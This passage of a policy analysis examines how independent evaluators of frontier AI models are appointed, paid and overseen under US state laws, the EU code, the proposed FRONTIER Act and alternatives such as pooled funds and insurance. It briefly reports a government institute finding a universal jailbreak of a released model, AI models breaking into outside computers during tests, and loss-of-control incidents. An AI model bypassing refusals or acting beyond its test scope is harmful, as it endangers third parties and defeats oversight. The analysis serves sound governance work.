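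The law does not require routine inspections like those a public board carries out on auditors of American companies. The agency investigates when it receives a complaint, and neither a lenient auditor nor its satisfied client is likely to make one. The auditor's staff are more likely to complain. AB 1405 forbids an auditor to stop them from reporting violations or to retaliate against them, which may be its most useful provision for catching dishonest reports.

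Registration is weak evidence of competence. Applicants describe their services, standards and certificates, and the agency publishes these descriptions with a statement that the state does not endorse the applicants. The law requires audit staff to have the necessary skills between them but sets no examination. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting satisfy the corresponding parts of AB 1405. If the agency finds that a licensed accountant has broken the law, it passes the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which has long experience of disciplining accountants but presumably less experience of judging AI safety audits.

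The second California law, SB 813, creates an official designation, "independent verification organisation" (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must write the criteria by 1 January 2028. An IVO may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The IVO must also not depend on that company for its operations or management.

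The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take into account false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. The list protects both developers and readers of the reports. If an IVO left a test network open to the internet, as happened in the Irregular cases, the agency could treat this as a cybersecurity lapse. If it discovered that an IVO had softened a report, it could treat that as a misrepresentation.

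Losing the designation will hurt an evaluator only as much as the designation is worth. SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer sued over harm caused by its model can point to an audit done under an approved standard, but the court may give it little weight. An earlier draft would have shielded developers from liability if they met an accredited body's standards, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Dropping the shield makes developers less likely to seek an IVO's approval, but it also makes a lenient IVO less valuable to them.

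CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic supported both California bills in August and that OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. Neither law requires a developer to buy an audit, so the companies gave up little by supporting them.

### The European code and its exceptions

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for them to show compliance. A developer that signs it commits to having independent outsiders evaluate its model in addition to its own staff, with two exceptions.

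The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer go without an independent evaluator in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that has already been through the process. The developer makes that judgement first but has to justify it to the EU's AI Office. The second is when the developer has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer can also decline to sign the Code and show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

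An evaluator qualifies under the Code if it knows the relevant risk, has experience testing models, keeps information secure, and has agreed to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. The last two conditions mainly protect the developer. The evaluator must be independent, but the list of qualifications does not mention who pays it or what other business it does with the developer.

The second exception could weaken the joint refusal discussed in the previous section. If every competent biology evaluator turned down a five-day test, the developer could say it had looked for an evaluator and failed to find one. But it would have difficulty claiming that it had searched in good faith if it had offered five days instead of the Code's usual 20.

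The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. These fines also fall on the developer, which gives it a strong reason to obtain an evaluation that the AI Office will accept. Hiring an evaluator with a reputation for leniency might then hurt the developer, but only if the AI Office examines evaluators' work closely enough to recognize the leniency.

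The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Rules | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Independence required | Who can sanction the evaluator | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | No financial interest between auditor and developer | Nobody under the Act; the Attorney General can penalise the developer | In effect 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
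| California AB 1405 | Left to the audited company | The audited company may pay | No relationship likely to impair independence; limits on job talks and recent employees | The Government Operations Agency, by removal and referral; the accountancy board for accountants | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an IVO | The assessed company may pay, whatever the result | No operational or management dependence | The Government Operations Agency, by suspending or ending the designation | In effect 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
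| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Left open | "Independent", with no test of funding among the qualifications | Nobody under the Code; the Commission can fine the developer | Since 2025; fines since August 2026 |

California's agency is the only body in the table with a specific power over evaluators, and neither of its laws was in effect by the end of November 2026. No official could therefore have struck an evaluator off the register or withdrawn an IVO designation by then. General laws against fraud and deceptive business practices already apply to evaluators, but they require someone to prove deception, which is difficult when the evaluator's offence is wording a paragraph too mildly.

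### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

California's IVOs are a mild version of a larger idea that AI Frontiers traces to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who proposed "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball, who has argued for what he calls private governance. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

In this model, the government sets an outcome, such as adequate protection against catastrophic risk, but does not prescribe how to test for it. Private organisations propose their own methods. The government licenses the organisations whose methods seem good enough, and each developer hires one. Supporters argue that officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that a test written into a statute would soon be out of date. Competition between the licensed organisations is supposed to keep the methods current.

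In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea, and Kalkar and colleagues also list an Ohio bill for a voluntary licence.

The most ambitious proposal is the federal FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. In early September, LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

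The bill contains two outside checks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Each large developer would hire an auditor to confirm that it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether the framework, if followed, is adequate. A developer counts as very large if, over three years, it earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Kalkar and colleagues report that an IVO would assess these developers every six months.

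Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Department of Commerce would issue the licences. An applicant would have to submit a plan that sets out its tests, how it would keep them current, and how it would make developers correct a deficiency. The official in charge would have to find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent "from the artificial intelligence industry". Taken literally, this condition is harder to meet than independence from the developer under assessment, since an IVO that developers pay might earn all its income from that industry. The bill leaves the details to later regulations, including the rules on disclosing an IVO's funding sources.

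The official would have to revoke an IVO's licence if, for example, its plan was misleading, it departed from the plan in a way that impaired its work, or it lost its independence. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of protection against catastrophic risk, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

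That exception would give an IVO a reason to put bad news in writing, because an IVO that played down a danger would lose the defence that could save its licence. In the other arrangements, an evaluator that does this mostly risks its reputation. A cautious IVO might report every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find, but this seems less dangerous than understating weaknesses.

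According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would also override state laws that place new duties on developers regarding risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Those laws probably include Illinois's audit requirement. AB 1405 might survive because its duties fall on auditors.

### Would developers choose the most lenient verifier?

An AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would usually choose and pay the IVOs that certify them under these schemes. An IVO that demanded expensive changes would lose customers to one that demanded fewer, so competition may push standards down. Supporters expect competition to improve IVOs' methods. The essay proposes compulsory insurance instead of these schemes.

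Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, accepts part of this. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom argues that the FRONTIER Act, which it helped to draft, would address this risk by letting the government revoke an evaluator's licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field".

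The reply is a good one on the size of the penalty. The government could take away all of an IVO's licensed work at once, and that work might well be worth more than the $12 million needed to keep the evaluator honest in the earlier example. Licensing also sets a minimum standard, because an IVO could not lawfully compete by offering weaker tests than those in its approved plan.

Waiting for results in the field is a weak way to judge IVOs. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such events should be rare even if verifiers are careless. Suppose that each year a strict IVO's clients have a 0.5% chance of causing one, while a lenient IVO's clients have a 2% chance. The lenient IVO's clients would still have about a 94% chance of getting through three years without a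 catastrophe, compared with about 98.5% for the strict IVO's. A regulator that judged both IVOs by their disaster records would probably rate them equally.

The official could act before a model hurts anyone, since a model can lack adequate protection without having caused harm. But inadequate protection would be hard to prove. The bill treats protection as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to calculate either. An IVO that had passed a dangerous model could argue that the expected benefits to medicine or the economy were enormous.

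To notice a lenient verifier, a regulator would therefore need earlier and clearer evidence, such as near misses. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Illinois Act counts these only if they cause death or bodily injury or amount to a catastrophe. Under the federal definition, officials could compare each incident with the last verification report to see whether the IVO had examined the safeguard that failed. Several missed weaknesses at the same IVO would justify a closer look, though one would prove little.

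Counting how often each IVO approves a developer would be of limited help in detecting leniency, because each IVO would do few assessments. If five developers qualified as very large and each had two assessments a year, four IVOs would share ten assessments, or two or three each. An IVO that approved everything might be lenient, or it might happen to have the most careful client.

A regulator could learn more by repeating some of the work, if it had the IVO's records, a stored copy of the model, and staff who could rerun the tests and add harder ones. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests AI models and could do some of this. Honest evaluators also miss things, so the regulator should ask questions about a single failure before moving to revocation.

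It would also help to know when a developer changes verifier. American listed companies have to announce a change of auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one, because a company may be looking for someone more agreeable. The same rule for IVOs would impose little burden, and with so few developers a regulator could follow up every case. The rule should also cover verifiers dropped before they finish a report, because the public would otherwise never see their findings.

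Even a regulator with all this evidence might hesitate to revoke a licence. If only two or three IVOs could competently assess a model's biological risks, closing one would leave its clients without a verifier and increase the workload of the remaining IVOs. The clients would probably object. Smaller sanctions, such as fines, a compulsory second review or a ban on taking new clients, would be easier to use and so might deter more. The bill provides for rules on corrective action as well as loss of licence, and those rules could allow some of these smaller sanctions.

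### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Newsom signed the California laws, six technology companies signed the White House Accord at an event with President Trump. CNBC describes the accord as a single page that encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that signed it and then hired no auditor or evaluator would not have broken any law. The company would face greater legal risk if it falsely told customers that it had passed an independent audit, because that could be a deceptive claim.

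Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Her example is a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped to design. AB 1405 will forbid this in covered audits from 2029, but a developer could use such a firm now and still claim to have honoured the accord. She also warns that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system.

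Avani Desai's article discloses that she is the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments. She recommends minimum qualifications for assessors, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. These measures would probably bring business to Schellman and disadvantage small research groups without accreditation. Her description of the gap is still correct, and she concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

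OpenAI linked its agreement with Goodfire, which covers help with training runs, to its commitments under the accord. Under the Illinois Act, a developer that presented such help as its annual audit could face a penalty, because the work would not have checked whether the developer complied with the Act. The accord lacks key definitions and has no comparable test, so OpenAI can count Goodfire as an outside evaluator if it wishes.

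## Who else could appoint or pay evaluators?

The laws in Illinois, California and the EU mostly let developers choose their evaluators, and usually leave developers to pay them. Other parties could take on either role. Donors already pay some evaluators, and some governments test models with their own staff. An industry fund, an insurer or a regulator could also choose the evaluator, even if the developer still paid.

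### Donors

METR is the best test of whether donations can replace developers' fees. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Its supporters include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR refuses a donation even if an employee of a frontier AI company only directed it.

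METR does not seem to be short of money. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the problem is finding researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The article lists about 35 staff and a top advertised salary of $503,000. If all 35 earned that much, salaries would total about $17.6 million a year, and $71 million would cover four years. METR has other costs, and its donors may spread their commitments over several years, but it evidently doesn't need developers' fees to keep going.

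When donations fund an evaluator, the developer no longer pays it but still controls access, and often publication. This was true of METR's unpaid review of an Anthropic risk report in spring 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses in an appendix that Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything. It had also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared.

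By October METR had better terms. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to redactions of information such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR was unpaid in both cases, so its funding can't explain the improvement. METR had wanted the veto removed since the spring, and Anthropic's public promise in September to embed outside evaluators probably helped.

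METR has acknowledged pressure to stay on cordial terms with developers. It could reduce that pressure by giving up free computing and paying the normal price for models already on sale. But unreleased models are not on sale, so METR would still need the developer's consent to test one, however much money it received from donors.

### Do the donors have a conflict of interest?

METR's list of supporters illustrates the ties between AI investors, charities and evaluators that Bak-Coleman criticised in November. The list includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic in 2021.

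People, like money, move between developers, funders and evaluators. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. He now runs Guidelight, another member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

Bak-Coleman expects his critics to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that individual motives are irrelevant, because an evaluator also has to look independent to a public that can't inspect them. That is a fair standard for a body that asks for the public's trust. Donors could push an evaluator in either direction, though. A donor with AI shares might like a reassuring report, but many of these donors give because they fear an AI catastrophe, and they might prefer an alarming one.

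Evaluators usually defend themselves by citing a shortage of outside experts, and this defence has a technical basis. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnes explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR therefore needs people those developers might otherwise hire, and has to pay enough to compete for them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, goes further. He told Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, and that a role with no counterpart can't be audited.

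Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also evaluate models. They could widen the pool of evaluators, although many academics also rely on developers for model access and computing power.

The scarcity of experts is a good reason to hire a former OpenAI engineer, but not to accept money from an Anthropic shareholder, because a donor doesn't need to know how to train a model. METR could turn down donors with large AI holdings and still keep all its researchers, and after raising $71 million it may be able to afford to. A smaller evaluator might have to choose between such a donor and a developer's fee. The donor is probably the better choice, because donors don't usually decide who tests the next model.

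### A fund that developers pay into

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) think donations are too unpredictable to support a whole field. They propose an AI Assessment Fund, into which each leading developer would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so contributions would grow automatically with that spending. Companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large American companies.

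The fund would choose and pay the assessors. It would also decide who qualifies, for example by requiring red-teaming experience and good security. It would keep a list of approved methods that could change with the technology. After a set period, an assessor would have to move to a different developer.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that this would also reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money. The developers' Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. The Forum's existing AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute managed at first, is a precedent.

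This plan would reduce a developer's influence more than philanthropic funding does. A developer could no longer reward a mild report by hiring the same firm again, which removes most of the gain from playing down a danger in the earlier incentive example. But developers would still have influence as a group, and although they compete, they all benefit from quick, cheap tests. Koivula and Tlaie don't specify whether "input from industry" means a few comments on a draft or half the seats on the board.

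The contributions would also be voluntary. If one of five equal contributors threatened to leave after a harsh report, the fund would stand to lose a fifth of its income. It could survive that more easily than a small evaluator could survive losing its main client, but the threat would still put pressure on its managers. Koivula and Tlaie want the scheme to punish developers that retaliate against assessors, yet the obvious punishment, expulsion, would save the developer money. A compulsory levy would solve this. Compulsory fees from listed companies already support the American board that inspects auditors.

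Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or public funding in the long term, so it might contribute to the fund. But a voluntary fund couldn't force developers to let evaluators test their models. Koivula and Tlaie write that assessors must have sufficient access, and suggest secure test environments and encrypted analysis to protect secrets. Gujarat combined its central pool with random assignment and back-checks, and the fund would need something like both.

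### Governments that test models themselves

When a public institute does the testing, the developer controls little except access. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 showed how much that control matters.

The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model it had tested on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI still planned to sell it to the public and rely on safeguards to make it refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users.

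The institute also tested those safeguards, and in six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's refusals across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it fixed the problem, and that other outside red-teamers confirmed the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the safeguards now worked, without official confirmation.

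Transformer notes that OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts, and it does not call GPT-5.5 unsafe. It objects that OpenAI made the final decision and had no duty to listen to the testers. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo drew a similar conclusion in his interview with NPR, calling for laws that require outside evaluations and set how extensive they should be.

A narrower rule would have dealt with this case. If a tester breaks a safeguard and the developer repairs it, the tester should get to try again before launch. The retest might have taken only a few days, since the institute's staff already knew the model and had needed only six hours the first time. Without such a rule, a developer can learn about a hole from a government test, patch it, and launch a version the government never checked.

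Public institutes also hire from the same small group of experts as everyone else, and they answer to politicians. In April the US Commerce Department had reportedly picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It reversed that decision while he was joining and reportedly chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Whatever the reason, public evaluators may still depend on politicians' goodwill even if they don't need a developer's.

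### Insurers

Insurers could appoint and pay evaluators if developers had to buy liability insurance, as in the proposal published by AI Frontiers and mentioned in the previous section. The proposal relies on insurers because they would have to pay for the damage if they wrongly approved a dangerous model, whereas a licensed verifier that made the same mistake would risk its licence. An insurer would want the developer assessed before selling it a policy. The insurer would choose the evaluator, set the questions and pay for the assessment, then recover the cost through the premium.

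Suppose an insurer sells a developer $1 billion of cover for $10 million a year. The insurer's evaluator reports a 0.5% annual chance of a claim for the full amount, so the insurer expects to pay out an average of $5 million a year. If the evaluator was too lenient and the true chance is 2%, the insurer pays out an average of $20 million a year and loses $10 million. It therefore has a strong reason to want an accurate evaluation, even if the developer dislikes the result.

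It also has a reason to keep watching after it has sold the policy. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that insurers profit directly when their customers become safer, which is why car insurers offer safety training and track how people drive. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* gives an older example. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick. (One of the article's authors heads a company that underwrites AI risks and would gain from more demand for such insurance.)

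The argument works best for losses that are fairly common and not too large. Losses from a model breaking into a stranger's computers during a test, as in the Irregular cases, would fit well. The argument has several problems when applied to rare catastrophes, the most serious being the limit on what an insurer can pay.

An insurer might cover $1 billion of a disaster that would cause $100 billion of damage. If better testing cut the annual chance of that disaster from 2% to 1%, it would save the insurer an average of $10 million a year and society as a whole $1 billion. The insurer would have no financial reason to spend more than $10 million a year on that testing, although society would gain from spending far more. Its own capital would be at risk, as the proposal intends, but only for the first 1% of the loss.

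Raising the compulsory cover to $100 billion would correct the incentive only if someone could pay claims that large. LawAI notes that insurers' capital limits how much risk they can carry, and that unpredictable losses force them to hold more of it in reserve. A widely used model could also fail in many places at once, so an insurer couldn't rely on most of its customers making no claim in a given year, as a car insurer can.

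AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more capital from investors through catastrophe bonds. An investor in such a bond earns high interest but loses money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and regulators could require AI developers to issue them. The bonds would spread losses more widely. But investors would still need to estimate how likely the disaster is, and they have no long record of AI catastrophes to base an estimate on.

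Insurers have trouble pricing even the ordinary risks of AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US authorities for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that the basic problem is that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security.

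The proposal is somewhat circular because it relies on insurance pricing to produce sound evaluations, which insurers need before they can price the risk. A law could help by giving insurers a right to inspect developers. But a careless insurer, like a lenient verifier, could go many years without a disaster while collecting premiums and winning customers from stricter rivals.

Liability insurance also pays only when the developer is legally liable. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, current US law generally requires the victim to prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. AI safety has few such precautions, so an insurer could owe nothing even if its customer's model caused a disaster. Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will eventually offer discounts to developers with good assessments, but they agree that this would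 need stronger liability laws first.

### A regulator appoints and the firm pays

In Britain, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 separates payment from control more clearly. It lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority order an outside review of a bank or other financial firm. The reviewer, whom the Act calls a "skilled person", is usually an accountancy, consulting or law firm. A regulator might use a reviewer to find out whether a bank's checks against money laundering work.

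The regulator can do this in two ways:

| | The firm appoints | The regulator appoints |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The firm, but the regulator must nominate or approve the choice | The regulator |
| Who signs the contract with the reviewer | The firm | The regulator |
| Who pays | The firm | The regulator, which can recover the cost from the firm as a fee |
| Who sets the scope | The regulator | The regulator |
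| Who receives the report | The regulator, normally through the firm, which can comment first | The regulator, directly |

In both versions, the firm and its suppliers must give the reviewer all the help the reviewer reasonably needs, so a bank can't end access after four days if the review reasonably needs longer. The regulator can ask a court to enforce this duty.

When the firm signs the contract, the FCA's rules set some of the terms. The contract must allow the reviewer to take serious concerns to the regulator, and must waive any duty of confidentiality that would prevent this. It must also let the regulator enforce these terms itself, and the two parties may not change them without the regulator's consent. This solves a problem with ordinary evaluation contracts, in which the developer and the evaluator can agree to drop a promise of honest reporting. It matters much less that the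 firm signs the contract and pays the reviewer if the regulator can sue to enforce the terms.

The arrangement keeps the regulator better informed than the public, because skilled-person reports are normally confidential. In 2016, reviewers delivered one such report on how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The FCA published only a summary the following year. The business owners could not read the full report until February 2018, when a committee of MPs published it after it had leaked.

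Many reviewers also sell other services to banks, so the regulator has to check for conflicts of interest like Accenture's with Anthropic. A bank that can choose among several acceptable reviewers may prefer the most lenient. A reviewer who charges by the hour can also gain from finding reasons to prolong the review, since the bank pays rather than the regulator. An AI regulator could limit this by fixing the price in advance.

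Britain couldn't apply section 166 to AI developers, because it covers financial firms and the AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers. A new law would have to create the power and a regulator with enough technical staff to use it. An official who doesn't understand how developers train models will struggle to define the scope of a review, and may ask the developer to suggest one.

### One possible design

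The next table compares what each alternative would do to the four powers.

| Alternative | Direction | Payment | Contract oversight | Control of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | Evaluator, within what the developer opens up | Donors | Donors decide on grants; the developer keeps its confidentiality terms | Developer |
| Pooled fund | Assessor, using methods the fund approves | Developers, through the fund | Fund | Developer |
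| Government testing | Public institute | Taxpayers | The institute's ministry | Developer, while testing is voluntary |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through the premium | Insurer | Developer, though the insurer can refuse cover |
| Skilled-person review | Regulator | The firm under review | Regulator, directly or through terms it can enforce | The law compels the firm |

A workable system could combine the pooled fund's money with the regulator's powers. In the United States, Congress could pass a law giving the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models, but the White House Accord in September signalled that the government did not want such a law for now.

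The Center writes a short list of questions that every biology assessment must answer. The evaluator, say SecureBio, chooses the methods and can add questions. OpenAI can comment on the plan but can't change it.

Every large developer would pay a compulsory annual levy in proportion to its capital spending. The Center would use that money to pay SecureBio a fixed price, whatever SecureBio found. If 12 assessments a year cost $2 million each, and repeat checks and administration cost another $6 million, the total would be $30 million. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05%, a levy on $60 billion of capital spending would cover it.

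Under contract oversight, the Center signs the contract and chooses SecureBio by lot from the qualified biology evaluators that have no other significant business with OpenAI. It then has a second team check a random sample of assessments against the test records and rerun some of the tests on a stored copy of the model.

The law requires OpenAI to give SecureBio access to the planned launch version, a helpful-only version and the relevant staff for at least 20 business days. If OpenAI changes the safeguards afterwards, SecureBio gets another five days with the final version before the launch. SecureBio sends the full report to the Center and to OpenAI's board. OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public version, but the Center decides whether to make them.

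Under these terms, SecureBio would have had enough time with Astra, and the British institute could have checked OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5. The main drawback for developers is delay. Five extra days before every launch would matter to a company racing a competitor, although the rule would hold up the competitor too.

The weakest point of this design is the Center. It belongs to a department whose main job is to promote American business, and an administration that wanted a model released quickly could appoint a director who asked easy questions. Evaluators would also depend on one customer for all their government-ordered work. Suppose that work is worth $12 million to an evaluator, and an adverse report lowers the evaluator's chance of staying on the Center's list by ten percentage points. The evaluator would then gain an expected $1.2 million by playing down a danger, twice as much as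 in the earlier example with a single developer.

The lottery doesn't prevent this, because the Center still decides which evaluators enter it. Congress could give the director a fixed term, let evaluators appeal to a court if the Center removes them, and make the Center publish its questions before each assessment so outside biologists could point out any it had missed.
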